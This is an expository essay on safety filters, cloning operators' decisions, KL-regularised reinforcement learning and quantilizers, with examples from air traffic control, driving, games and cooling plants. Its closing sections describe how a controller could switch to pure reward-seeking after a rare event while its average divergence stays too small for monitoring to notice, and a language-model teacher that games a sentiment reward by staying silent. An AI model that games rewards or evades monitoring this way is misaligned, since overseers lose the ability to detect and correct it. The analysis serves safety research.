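The filter also chose the wrong direction. If B could turn at once, a left turn of 41 degrees at 9 miles would have kept the aircraft 5 miles apart for the rest of the encounter. The filter rejected that turn because the turn would have reduced the separation slightly faster in the first six seconds. Lowering γ to 0.05 would make the filter intervene at about 26 miles, but it would then also turn aircraft that were already going to pass 10 miles apart.

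The fault is that *h* includes the distance between the aircraft but not where they are heading. A better *h* is the smallest separation that would occur if the filter used its best avoiding manoeuvre from now on, minus 5 miles. This value falls while the controller delays and reaches zero at the last moment when an escape is possible. As long as it is positive, some safe action exists by definition.

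Constructing a valid *h* is difficult, which *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) calls a well-known drawback of these filters. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) states that the computation needed for an exact solution on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the function, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the approximation is.

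The guarantee also requires a correct model, because the filter uses it to predict the next state. If a pilot takes 12 seconds longer than expected to begin a turn, two aircraft closing at 10 miles a minute lose another 2 miles of separation. A designer can allow for known errors by adding a margin to *h*, but the filter will then intervene more often.

Finally, the rule has to cover the hazard. A filter that keeps every pair of aircraft 5 miles apart gives no protection from a thunderstorm unless the designer included storms in *h*. It also permits situations where aircraft are safe now but will collide if the radio fails, a gap that mattered in tests of real prototypes.

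### When a filter overrides a clone

A filter can push a clone into states that are missing from its training data, which is another source of covariate shift. In the crossing example, the operators all turned B left in good time, so the data include no aircraft that is close to the crossing point and has just turned slightly right. The clone's next proposal may therefore be poor, in which case the filter overrides it again and moves the aircraft into a state even further from the data.

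Small overrides can add up even when the proposing controller is reliable. Autenrieb and colleagues simulated a drone that flew towards a goal past two spherical obstacles. The standard filter makes the smallest change it can at each step, but this can lead to states that need larger or repeated changes later. They trained a network to estimate how much total intervention would be needed later and had the filter take the estimate into account. Over 100 new starting positions, this reduced total intervention by about half. The filter still enforced the safety rule as a hard constraint, so a poor estimate could cause unnecessary intervention but could not make the filter unsafe.

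The estimate applies only to one fixed controller that proposes actions, in this case a simple formula. A developer who retrains a clone after every round of corrections would have to retrain the estimate too. The improved filter may also override an action that is safe for now in order to avoid a larger override later, and a supervisor could easily mistake this for a fault.

#### Recording demonstrations with the filter on

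One answer is to have operators give demonstrations with the safety layer on, and to keep the same layer on when the clone is in control. The recorded states then include the ones the layer produces. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, tried this with 20 people who flew a simulated lunar lander. The layer had no information about where the person wanted to go. It took over near obstacles. Elsewhere, it passed on the person's commands except those that opposed its own safe choice.

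Participants flew safely to the edge of the screen in 96.0% of trials with the layer and 38.5% without it. In the hardest setting, a narrow passage between two obstacles, participants who started without the layer never succeeded, so they produced no successful flights for a network to copy.

The researchers then trained a network on successful flights made with the layer. In the narrow passage, the network hit obstacles without the layer but could get through with it. There is much less evidence for the network than for the people, because the paper only plots ten successful flights in each of two settings and gives no success rate.

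The layer also changed how people flew. In the simplest setting, successful flights with the layer took an average of 27.0 seconds, compared with 15.5 without it, and ended at about a third of the speed. A clone trained on flights with the layer copies the operator and the layer together, so a supervisor who had only seen the operators fly without the layer would expect the clone to fly faster and less upright.

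Historical logs contain this kind of data only if operators were already working with the filter. Otherwise, a grid company would have to install the filter in its control room and record its operators for some time before training a controller. That would at least give future supervisors experience of the filter's interventions.

#### Sudden and gradual overrides

Oh and colleagues tested how overrides feel to the person being overridden. They had 83 people drive in a realistic racing simulator. A "last-resort" filter did nothing until the car was about to reach a point where it could no longer avoid leaving the track or hitting another car, then took over completely. The researchers' own filter acted earlier and changed the driver's steering, throttle and brakes as little as the rule allowed.

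The gradual filter gave drivers a greater sense of control, more comfort and more satisfaction than the last-resort filter, and it prevented failures at least as well. Compared with no help, it improved safety and satisfaction without reducing comfort or the sense of control. Oh et al. connect abrupt takeovers to the "automation surprise" that pilots have experienced.

These drivers felt their own actions being corrected, whereas a supervisor watches a filter correct a machine. The researchers asked how the help felt but did not ask anyone to predict it. A gradual filter also intervenes more often, so a supervisor would have to learn more departures from the clone's usual behaviour, though each would be smaller. Either filter would be easier to follow if the display showed the clone's proposed action next to the one the filter chose.

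#### Separating the layers

Another approach uses different layers to handle different kinds of error. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, point out that even a perfect copy of an expert would drift into new states because of wind and errors in the developer's model of the vehicle. In their design, an imitation policy in the middle layer issues commands, and an adaptive controller below it corrects for disturbances and model errors so that the vehicle moves as the policy's model predicts.

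One method trains the imitation policy to match both the expert's action and how that action would change if the state changed slightly. This addresses the problem in the cooling-plant example, where the network had learned the right action at the usual temperature but the wrong response to a deviation from it. If the expert is a program, it can supply these responses, but a log of human decisions contains them only if the operators faced slightly different states often enough.

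The result is a mathematical bound on how far the real distribution of states can be from the expected one. A designer could use it to choose a safety margin. The bound applies to the distribution, so it does not exclude a rare large deviation in a single run. It also depends on assumptions about the vehicle's stability and the behaviour that the model leaves out. The researchers tested the design only in numerical experiments.

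### Learning the rules from operators' records

With all of these methods, someone has to state the rule. Experienced operators follow some unwritten rules, so researchers have tried to infer constraints from what operators do, an approach called inverse constraint learning. It resembles inverse reinforcement learning, except that the developer supplies the goal and the algorithm infers the constraints.

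It is hard to tell from a log whether operators avoided an action because it was forbidden or because they never needed it. If no aircraft in the log ever crossed a certain block of airspace, that block might be a military zone, or it might lie between routes that nobody had a reason to leave.

The log helps to separate these explanations only when the missing action would have been useful. If crossing the block would have saved 10 miles in 20 recorded cases, and operators would have taken such a shortcut 30% of the time if they could, the probability that none of them did is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in 1,000. A prohibition then looks likely, although a shared habit would leave the same record. If crossing would have saved nothing, its absence from the log is not evidence of a prohibition.

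A controller that treats every unrecorded action as forbidden cannot take unusual actions it may need in an emergency. If it treats them all as permitted, it may enter the military zone the first time doing so would save fuel.

Papadopoulos and Vouros convey the constraints through demonstrations instead of stating them. Their program, SCOPIL, learns by reinforcement to reach a goal quickly, with an adjustable penalty for choosing different actions from the demonstrator's in the recorded states. They tested it on a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole. The demonstrator kept the marble above a line and outside a circle, but the reward did not include either rule.

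| | Average breaches per game | Average steps per game |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPIL | 0.087 | 19.8 |
| Program that infers the constraints | 1.54 | 17.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no demonstrations | 1.99 | 16.8 |

SCOPIL broke the rules far less often, but its games were slightly slower. With nine constraints instead of two, its average rose to 1.71 breaches per game. All the tests started from the same positions as the demonstrations, so they show little about how it handles unfamiliar states. The demonstrations also contained a few breaches.

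SCOPIL allows a distance δ between the policy and the demonstrator. Papadopoulos and Vouros equate δ = 0 with hard constraints, which they leave to future work, but a zero distance would mean copying the demonstrator exactly, including the demonstrator's breaches. The trained policy satisfies the constraints only softly. Because SCOPIL never produces an explicit rule, a supervisor can't inspect what it has learned and a designer can't put it into a safety filter. A limit that is already in the rulebook, such as the 5-mile minimum, is easier and safer to write down than to learn.

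### Project Bluebird's copy of London's airspace

Project Bluebird found that writing down everything good operators do is much harder than writing down a minimum distance. The project is investigating what AI agents could do in air traffic control, and has built a detailed simulation to train and test them. NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter run it with funding from the British government's research agency, and more than 40 experts work on it, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird* page.

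*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes this simulation. The simulation covers the upper airspace that NATS controls from its London centre, divided into 32 basic sectors. The data comprise more than 20 million flights since 2016, with aircraft positions about every six seconds, air traffic controllers' instructions, and the agreements between sectors. A researcher can let an agent control one sector while the simulation replays the recorded traffic around it. Aircraft in that sector respond to the agent's instructions, and a simple model of the pilot adds realistic delays.

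The twin varies how aircraft behave, because two airliners of the same type may climb at different rates depending on their weight, the weather or the airline's procedures. Without this variation, a learning program could memorize exact flight paths in the simulation and then perform badly in real traffic. The twin therefore draws each aircraft's performance from a statistical model fitted to past flights. It also gives agents a wind forecast but not the actual wind.

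Its most likely predictions are more accurate than those of the industry's standard model. For Boeing 737-800s descending during one week in July 2019, the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, against 1,009 for the standard model. Over one minute, a 566-foot-per-minute error adds up to more than half of the 1,000-foot minimum vertical separation, so a safety filter using the better model would still need a generous margin for descending aircraft.

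The twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so an agent can complete a half-hour exercise in 36 seconds. Reinforcement learning needs this speed because training takes many thousands of hours of simulated traffic.

In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) list the evidence that would show the twin is realistic enough for its purpose, but they don't yet claim to have met that standard. Their argument covers accuracy and fidelity but not safety. The twin also simplifies the busy lower airspace around London's airports.

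According to NATS (2026), a platform based on the technology also helped to assess trainee air traffic controllers in autumn 2025. Aerospace America reported that the project planned an experiment for 2026 in which an agent would receive live traffic data. The results do not appear to have been published.

### A trainee exam for machines

The project gave its agents an exam based on the one NATS trainees take, instead of inventing a score. Carvell and colleagues adapted it from a five-month basic course whose content follows British regulations. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, but they don't see the exam exercises until the test.

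Trainees are graded on six competencies. The project kept four of them for the agents: safety, controlling (giving effective instructions), planning, and coordination (delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed). It left out radio communication and human factors such as resilience after a mistake.

Each agent controls traffic for three half-hour runs while an instructor watches. The instructor grades every competency on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report explaining the grades. A separate assessor then reads all the reports and decides, without a fixed pass mark, whether each competency is satisfactory. A small isolated error rarely leads to failure, but a repeated flaw in technique may. To pass, an agent must be satisfactory in every competency.

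To check whether instructors grade consistently, the researchers had at least seven of them grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors' scores was 0.59, and Kendall's W was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With seven raters, either figure can almost be calculated from the other, so they count as one finding of moderate agreement. Instructors agreed as closely on the agents' runs as on the trainees'. One instructor's grade is still a rough measurement, so the written reports and the separate assessor are important.

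The first two candidates were Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers wrote after interviewing experts extensively, talking with instructors and studying the training materials. Its main rules keep aircraft apart, and a second set shortens their routes and reduces the time they spend below cruising level.

Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and levels. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies these plans, concentrating on the better ones, to find efficient routes that keep aircraft apart and deliver them as agreed. Neither agent learned from recorded decisions, so their results don't show how well imitation works.

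The table shows which competencies the assessor judged satisfactory.

| Agent and trial | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | no | no | no | yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | no | no | no | no |
| Hawk, August 2025 | no | yes | yes | yes |

In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their agreed exit levels. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors, and Hawk did not try to have it circle while it changed level. The assessor also found that Hawk did not always consider the wider traffic when making short-term plans.

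The developers changed Hawk's rules to make it detect conflicts earlier, position aircraft in advance and give exit levels more priority. In August every aircraft reached its agreed level, and the assessor noted consistent forward planning. These changes were to Hawk's logic, whereas the account that CANSO published attributes one agent's problems to processing power.

### Why safety stayed unsatisfactory

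Neither agent let two aircraft get closer than the minimum separation, so a safety filter that checked only actual separation would have flagged nothing in any run. But the assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety, and found that Hawk had given one unsafe instruction and had failed to ensure separation six times.

Ensuring separation means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. Suppose an autonomous controller detects the conflict between A and B and plans to turn B 15 degrees left in two minutes. If B turns as planned, the aircraft will pass 7.9 miles apart, well above the minimum. If the radio fails before the turn, they will pass 2.1 miles apart. Turning B immediately removes this risk, because the aircraft will then pass 10.7 miles apart without further instructions.

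The same applies to climbs. An air traffic controller who wants an aircraft to climb through another's level first clears it to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, and lets it continue only when the way is clear. A program that predicts the two will miss each other may clear the first to climb without stopping. This usually works, but it depends on an accurate prediction of the rate of climb, and the twin's figures for descents show how wrong such predictions can be.

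Designers can write this standard as a rule, but it has to apply to a hypothetical future. Mallard comes close to applying such a rule. Before it issues an instruction, it simulates the next hour with normal traffic, changes in the wind and slow pilots. It also simulates 15 minutes in which the radio has failed and every aircraft keeps following its last instruction. It accepts a plan only if the aircraft stay apart in all of these cases. Otherwise, it looks for the part of the plan that caused the conflict, tries another standard solution and simulates the whole sector again.

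Kent and colleagues argue that agents like Hawk assume a standard manoeuvre will be safe in a familiar situation, when it may create a worse conflict later. Mallard has so far resolved conflicts only in simplified scenarios. Air traffic controllers who reviewed its behaviour found that it matched expert reasoning, but Mallard hasn't taken the exam.

### What encoding expertise achieved

Each agent did best on the requirements its developers had specified explicitly. Falcon was constrained to meet the agreed exit conditions, and it scored perfectly on coordination. Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling in the January runs, though the assessor failed both. Carvell and colleagues attribute Hawk's higher score to the interviews, which gave it techniques that instructors recognized. Falcon's paths tended to be highly optimized rather than orderly and repeatable.

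Written rules also made Hawk easy to correct, because its developers could read a comment about late planning and change the relevant logic. To correct a clone, they would have to collect new demonstrations, retrain it and check what else had changed.

However, the interviews did not teach Hawk everything that experts do. Fail-safe control underlies the whole basic course, and Hawk still failed at it twice. Experts may find it easier to describe the moves they make than the possibilities they guard against. Hawk was close to a passing grade, as Pepper and colleagues say, if all four competencies count equally, but safety is the core of the job and this was an exam for beginners.

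A clone might pick up some fail-safe habits that nobody thought to write down. If air traffic controllers routinely stop a climb 1,000 feet below other traffic, the log will contain thousands of examples. But the clone would have no record of the radio failures that make this habit worthwhile, so it might not apply it to an unfamiliar conflict. The twin holds the instructions needed to train such a clone, but the five mature agents that Pepper and colleagues list use methods such as rules, search, optimisation and reinforcement learning. A clone with a Mallard-style check on its proposals would be a particularly useful candidate for the exam.

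The exam also does not measure predictability, because instructors graded what the agents had done and did not have to forecast what they would do next. A supervisor may learn to anticipate Hawk sooner than Falcon, since Hawk's technique is more recognizable. The project could easily check this by adding a forecasting test to the exam.

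## Improving on operators while staying close to their behaviour

A safety filter can stop a cloned controller from breaking a rule, but it doesn't help the controller choose well among permitted actions. Reinforcement learning can find better actions than the operators', though a supervisor may not expect them. Human-regularised training is a compromise in which the developer clones the operators' decisions, freezes the clone, and trains a second policy by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the clone.

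Let Q(a) be the value of taking action *a* in the current state, including its later effects, and let π_human(a) be the probability that the clone gives it. The new policy π maximizes

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ · Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / π_human(a)]

The first sum is the expected value of the controller's choice. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clone, which is the logarithm of the controller's probability of choosing an action divided by the clone's, averaged over the controller's choices. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, large if the controller often does things that the clone would rarely do, and infinite if the controller ever does something to which the clone gives zero probability. The number λ is the penalty for each unit of divergence.

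The best policy has a simple form. Define

π*(a) = π_human(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives Q(a) = λ log [π*(a) · Z / π_human(a)]. Putting that into the objective cancels π_human and leaves

λ log Z − λ · Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / π*(a)]

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the best choice is π = π*. This controller takes the operators' probability for each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value.

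### What λ trades

In a version of the crossing example, 70% of operators climb aircraft A, 29% turn aircraft B, and 1% adjust both aircraft's speeds early enough that neither has to leave its route. The values of these actions are 0, 0.5 and 2 (all invented). The table shows the resulting policy for several values of λ. The last two columns give the expected log loss of a supervisor who expects the operators' mix of choices and of one who has learned the controller's actual probabilities.

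| λ | Climb A | Turn B | Change speeds | Average value | Loss, expects operators' mix | Loss, knows the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the clone) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.84 | 1.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 1.86 | 4.29 | 0.34 |

The gap between the last two columns equals the KL divergence, so λ is how much value the designer would give up to reduce it by one unit. This holds only if the supervisor's expectations match the clone's behaviour, which is doubtful for people like the Swedish air traffic controllers who misjudged their own habits.

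Lowering λ makes the controller steadily more competent, at least by the designer's measure of value, and steadily more surprising to a supervisor who expects the operators' mix of choices. A supervisor who is used to the controller will find it harder to predict than the clone at λ = 0.5, where it splits its choices three ways, but easier to predict than the clone at λ = 0.25, where it nearly always changes the speeds.

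If a controller always takes its most likely action, its choice instead changes abruptly as λ varies. It climbs A if λ is above 0.57, turns B if λ is between 0.45 and 0.57, and changes the speeds if λ is below 0.45. A developer who adjusts λ slightly between versions could change the controller's choice in many states at once.

### Games

Jacob, Wu and colleagues tested the idea in board games, where large records of human play exist (*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, 2021). They started from networks that imitate chess players of particular strengths, each trained on about 10 million games. Imitation worked less well for stronger players. The network that copied players rated 1900 to 1999 played hundreds of rating points below them, probably because it does not look ahead as they do.

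The researchers added a search that looks ahead from each position and weighs a move's estimated value against the probability that the imitating network gives it. This is approximately the same as maximizing value with a KL penalty. They also did this in Go, with a network trained on professional games. The table shows how often each program's top-ranked move matched the human player's.

| Players | Network alone | Search, best setting | Search, weakest pull towards the network |
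|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With a moderate penalty for departing from the network trained to imitate the players, search made the program more human-like, and with some of these settings it also won more than 90% of games against the network alone. Strength and human-likeness conflicted only when the penalty was too weak. Both could improve together because the penalty measures distance from the network, which was an imperfect model of the players. Adding some planning brought the program closer to how strong players choose.

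In Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances in which everyone moves at once, the settings that best matched human play did not clearly beat imitation at predicting human moves. But with λ = 0.1, the program matched the imitating network's accuracy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Two programs trained by reinforcement learning, including DORA, which used no human data, predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of the human moves. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but played poorly in the full game with anyone except copies of itself.

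All of these accuracy figures measure how well a program predicts people, and none of the players had to predict the program. People may find it easier to predict a program that would make the same move they would, but this is the third premise of the argument from imitation, and these experiments rely on it without testing it.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested agents with real people in a game based on Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen and have to work together. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with a model of human play. Agents trained with a human model as their partner did better with the model of human play. Games with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The agents trained with a human model weren't penalised for acting differently from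 it, so they could learn to work with people without behaving like them. The experiment measured the team's score, which depends on coordination but doesn't directly measure how well people could predict the agents' actions.

### Driving

Driving raises the same problem as Diplomacy, because a car has to fit in with other people's conventions. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a Waymo study, combines imitation of more than 100,000 miles of city driving with reinforcement learning from simple rewards. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes with many examples in the recordings. Adding reinforcement learning reduced failures in the hardest scenes by more than 38%.

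*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) used far less human data. The researchers cloned 30 minutes of driving from 200 recorded scenes and then trained a policy by self-play, in which it controlled every car. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise, and the simulator removed it if it hit another car or left the road. Apart from this, only a small penalty for departing from the clone influenced how it drove. The researchers then tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes. In the first three columns, the policy controlled one car while the others replayed what human drivers had done.

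| Policy | Reached destination | Left the road | Collided | Collided when all cars used the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Self-play without the penalty | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% | 6.4% |

Without the penalty, the policy collided three times as often when driving among recorded human drivers as among copies of itself. The penalty roughly halved its collisions with the recorded drivers. The policy trained with it still hit them no less often than the clone did, but the clone left the road so often that many of its cars had less time to hit anything.

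The penalty also made the driving more human-like. With it, cars in the training scenes strayed from the recorded human paths by an average of 0.54, compared with 1.32 without it and 0.31 for the clone. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed the lower collision rate to larger gaps between cars and a driving style that fitted the human drivers better.

The human data did not have to be very accurate. Errors in the estimates of the recorded drivers' actions sent more than 12% of cars off the road when those actions were replayed in the simulator. The regularised policy learned to ignore many of these actions because following them meant losing the reward. It still copied some of them, and a stronger regularisation penalty led to more cars leaving the road.

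Two years later, a larger team repeated this with a much faster simulator in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). They trained each policy for 20 billion steps of self-play, or about 63 years of driving, and varied the amount of human data the penalty was based on. Cars now also lost a point for colliding or leaving the road. The table shows how the policies performed among recorded human drivers in new scenes. An at-fault collision is one that the policy's car caused.

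| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Completed the trip safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play, 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play, 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play, 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation model, 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

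Using 30 minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds but more than doubled the share of cars that left the road, so the share of safe trips hardly changed. Using ten minutes of data gave a worse overall result than using none, presumably because a clone trained on so little data is a poor model of human drivers. The differences between the results with 30 minutes and 30 hours of data are mostly within the margin of error.

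The larger effect was on how the policy drove. Without human data, it sometimes drove through narrow gaps between other cars, whereas the regularised version waited for them to pass. Both may complete the trip safely, but a passenger or observer would probably find the second much easier to anticipate. Cornelisse and colleagues support this with measures of how closely the policy's behaviour resembles recorded driving. As in the 2024 study, they did not ask anyone to predict what the car would do, and the recorded drivers could not react to it.

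Both studies also calculate the divergence with the two policies swapped, as Σ π_human log (π_human / π). This version mainly penalizes the controller for dropping actions that people take, and penalizes new actions less. In the three-action example with λ = 1, it would give the speed change a probability of 0.46 instead of 0.06. A controller could spend half its time on an action that no operator ever takes and incur a penalty of only log 2, or 0.69. Jacob and colleagues found that the form of the penalty mattered little in their games. It matters more if the penalty is meant to limit a supervisor's surprise or to rule out dangerous actions.

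### A clone that is too sure of itself

The penalty can also be far too strong. For continuous actions, the clone usually predicts an average action and a variance σ². If the controller's average action differs from the clone's by *d*, the difference adds d²/(2σ²) to the divergence. A 3-degree difference in steering adds 4.5 if the clone's standard deviation is 1 degree, and 450 if it is 0.1 degrees.

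*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tests this effect with a clone whose average actions earned 60% of the best possible performance, changing only the variance of its actions. As the variance approached zero, the penalty and the size of the training updates exploded. Training became unstable, and the policy improved slowly or not at all.

Training on very consistent operators is likely to produce a clone like this, because their records contain few alternative actions. A value of λ that allows sensible improvements where operators disagree could then prevent them where operators always did the same thing. That is desirable only if the operators had a good reason to be consistent.

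### Cooling plants

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tried to improve on the existing control of chiller plants, which cool water for air conditioning. Their controller ran the plants at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The training logs came from a rule-based program that engineers had written from experience, so they contained no demonstrations by the plants' managers, who instead set limits and supervised the controller.

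Every five minutes, the controller reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the fixed limits. Ten neural networks then predict each combination's energy use and its effect on quantities such as water temperature over the next 15 minutes. The controller discards combinations likely to breach a limit and normally picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks.

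That penalty has a similar effect to the KL term. As in ThriftyDAgger, disagreement suggests unfamiliarity, so the penalty keeps the controller close to actions that are well represented in the data. But in 5% of decisions the controller favours promising actions on which the networks disagree, to learn about them. These experiments improve later versions but make the controller somewhat less predictable.

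The old program's log was poor training data. The program had used many of the same settings throughout, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's needs and to ignore the settings. The networks had small errors on the log but were useless for comparing settings. The researchers chose the inputs more carefully and finally trained only on data the new controller had collected, although they had about ten times as much from the old program. A controller can't learn to improve on operators from a log in which they always used the same settings.

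For three months at each site, the two controllers ran the plant on alternate days. After adjustment for outdoor temperature and demand, the new controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned the old program before the test, so the savings might be larger at an average plant. The new controller kept measured quantities within their limits about as often as the old one.

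The managers worked with Trane and the researchers to draw up 59 limits on the controller's settings and 24 on sensor readings. The managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable but had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some of the first rules conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that the old program took regularly, which the researchers discovered only when they compared the two programs' decisions. Trane and the researchers could each switch the new controller off at any time. It also handed control back to the old program automatically if it breached a limit by too much or found no permitted action, and Trane then had to switch it on again by hand.

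Some of the savings came from actions that a manager would not have expected. In one case, the cooled water was supposed to stay at or below 45°F, and the controller set a chiller to 47°F. The setting was correct because the chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor used to check the limit, which therefore read 45°F. A manager who knew only the limit would have taken the setting for a mistake. Luo and colleagues did not measure how well managers could foresee such choices.

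There is little sign of wide use since then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. However, Luo and colleagues write that their core algorithm is similar to the one used there.

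Another way to use existing rules is to clone them and then improve the clone by reinforcement learning, as Dey, Marzullo and colleagues (2023) do with a building's rule-based controller in *Reinforcement learning building control approach harnessing imitation learning*. Learning from scratch can take between four weeks' and 40 years' worth of data, and the early experiments can make occupants uncomfortable or damage equipment. Cloning the rules first avoids most of that, and engineers may trust a controller that begins with rules they know. However, the later training does not penalise the controller for departing from those rules. It only limits how far each update can move the controller from its previous version, so after many updates the controller may have little in common with the rules the engineers trusted.

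### Quantilizers

Staying close to operators can also limit the harm from a badly designed reward. In the three-action example, operators may avoid changing both speeds because pilots often respond too late, a problem the reward does not include. At λ = 0.25 the controller would change both speeds 91% of the time.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed a method with a firmer limit. MIRI's *New paper* explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by expected value and chooses at random from the top fraction *q* of a baseline distribution, such as what a human would do. With q = 0.1 in the example, the top tenth of operators' choices consists of the 1% that change speeds and 9% that turn B. The quantilizer multiplies these shares by ten, so it changes speeds with probability 0.10 and turns B with probability 0.90.

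No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the baseline. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

Σₐ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ π_human(a) c(a)

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the baseline. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. If the speed change does 100 units of hidden harm and the other actions do none, the operators cause 1 unit on average and the quantilizer 10. The regularised controller at λ = 0.25 causes 91, because its multiplier depends on the estimated value and has no such fixed cap. The quantilizer pays for this with a lower average value, 0.65 instead of 1.86. Its cap also limits surprise, since a supervisor who expects the operators' mix loses at most log(1/q), or 2.3, compared with one who knows the quantilizer's probabilities.

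A guarantee that a controller will cause at most ten times the operators' harm is only useful if the operators cause very little. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the related assumption that the people who write the reward may forget some failures but not the ones they often commit themselves. This assumption is questionable for an organisation whose operators and reward designers share blind spots. If air traffic controllers habitually solve conflicts late and nobody regards this as a fault, a quantilizer may well choose late solutions too.

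According to MIRI, quantilizers also perform poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the limit weakens with every choice. With q = 0.1, one action can become at most ten times as likely as it was for the operators, but a sequence of three can become 1,000 times as likely, and an autonomous controller makes hundreds of decisions a day. Applying the method once to a whole day's plan would keep the factor at ten, but would require a good model of how operators act over a day.

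### What a learned imitator fails to rule out

Both methods have to use a clone in place of the operators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this undermines the protection in new situations. Even if an operator would never take some action, a clone that wasn't trained on the situation has to give the action some probability, because its training data don't rule it out. Reinforcement learning can then find that unlikely action and make it more likely.

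A controller can be close to a clone of the operators without being close to the operators themselves. Suppose operators never send an aircraft into a certain block of airspace, and the clone does so with probability 0.001. The clone is still very close to the operators. A controller identical to the clone incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the operators is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could send aircraft into the block up to 10% of the time, because its bound is 100 times the clone's harm, not the operators'.

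Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the operators' behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. For any explanation that fits the records, another makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, such as two particular radars failing together, and from then on predicts that the operators will do whatever brings the most reward. The event isn't in the records, so they provide no evidence against the second explanation, which is less likely only because it takes longer to describe.

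If the exception adds 20 bits to the description, the second explanation has about a millionth of the weight of the first. A controller that switches to pure reward-seeking after the event then has a total divergence of at most 20 bits (13.9 nats), however long it continues. Over 10,000 decisions that averages at most 0.0014 nats per decision, which a developer monitoring the average would hardly notice. More records don't help much, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows extraordinarily slowly as records accumulate.

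They also tested for the effect in a real system. A language model played a teacher in a written conversation, and a second copy of the model wrote the student's replies. Training rewarded the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive, while capping the teacher's total divergence from the original model at 10 or 20. With a cap of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which reliably received a neutral score. Starting this pattern used up much of the permitted divergence, but continuing it added little, because after several silences the original model also predicted more silence.

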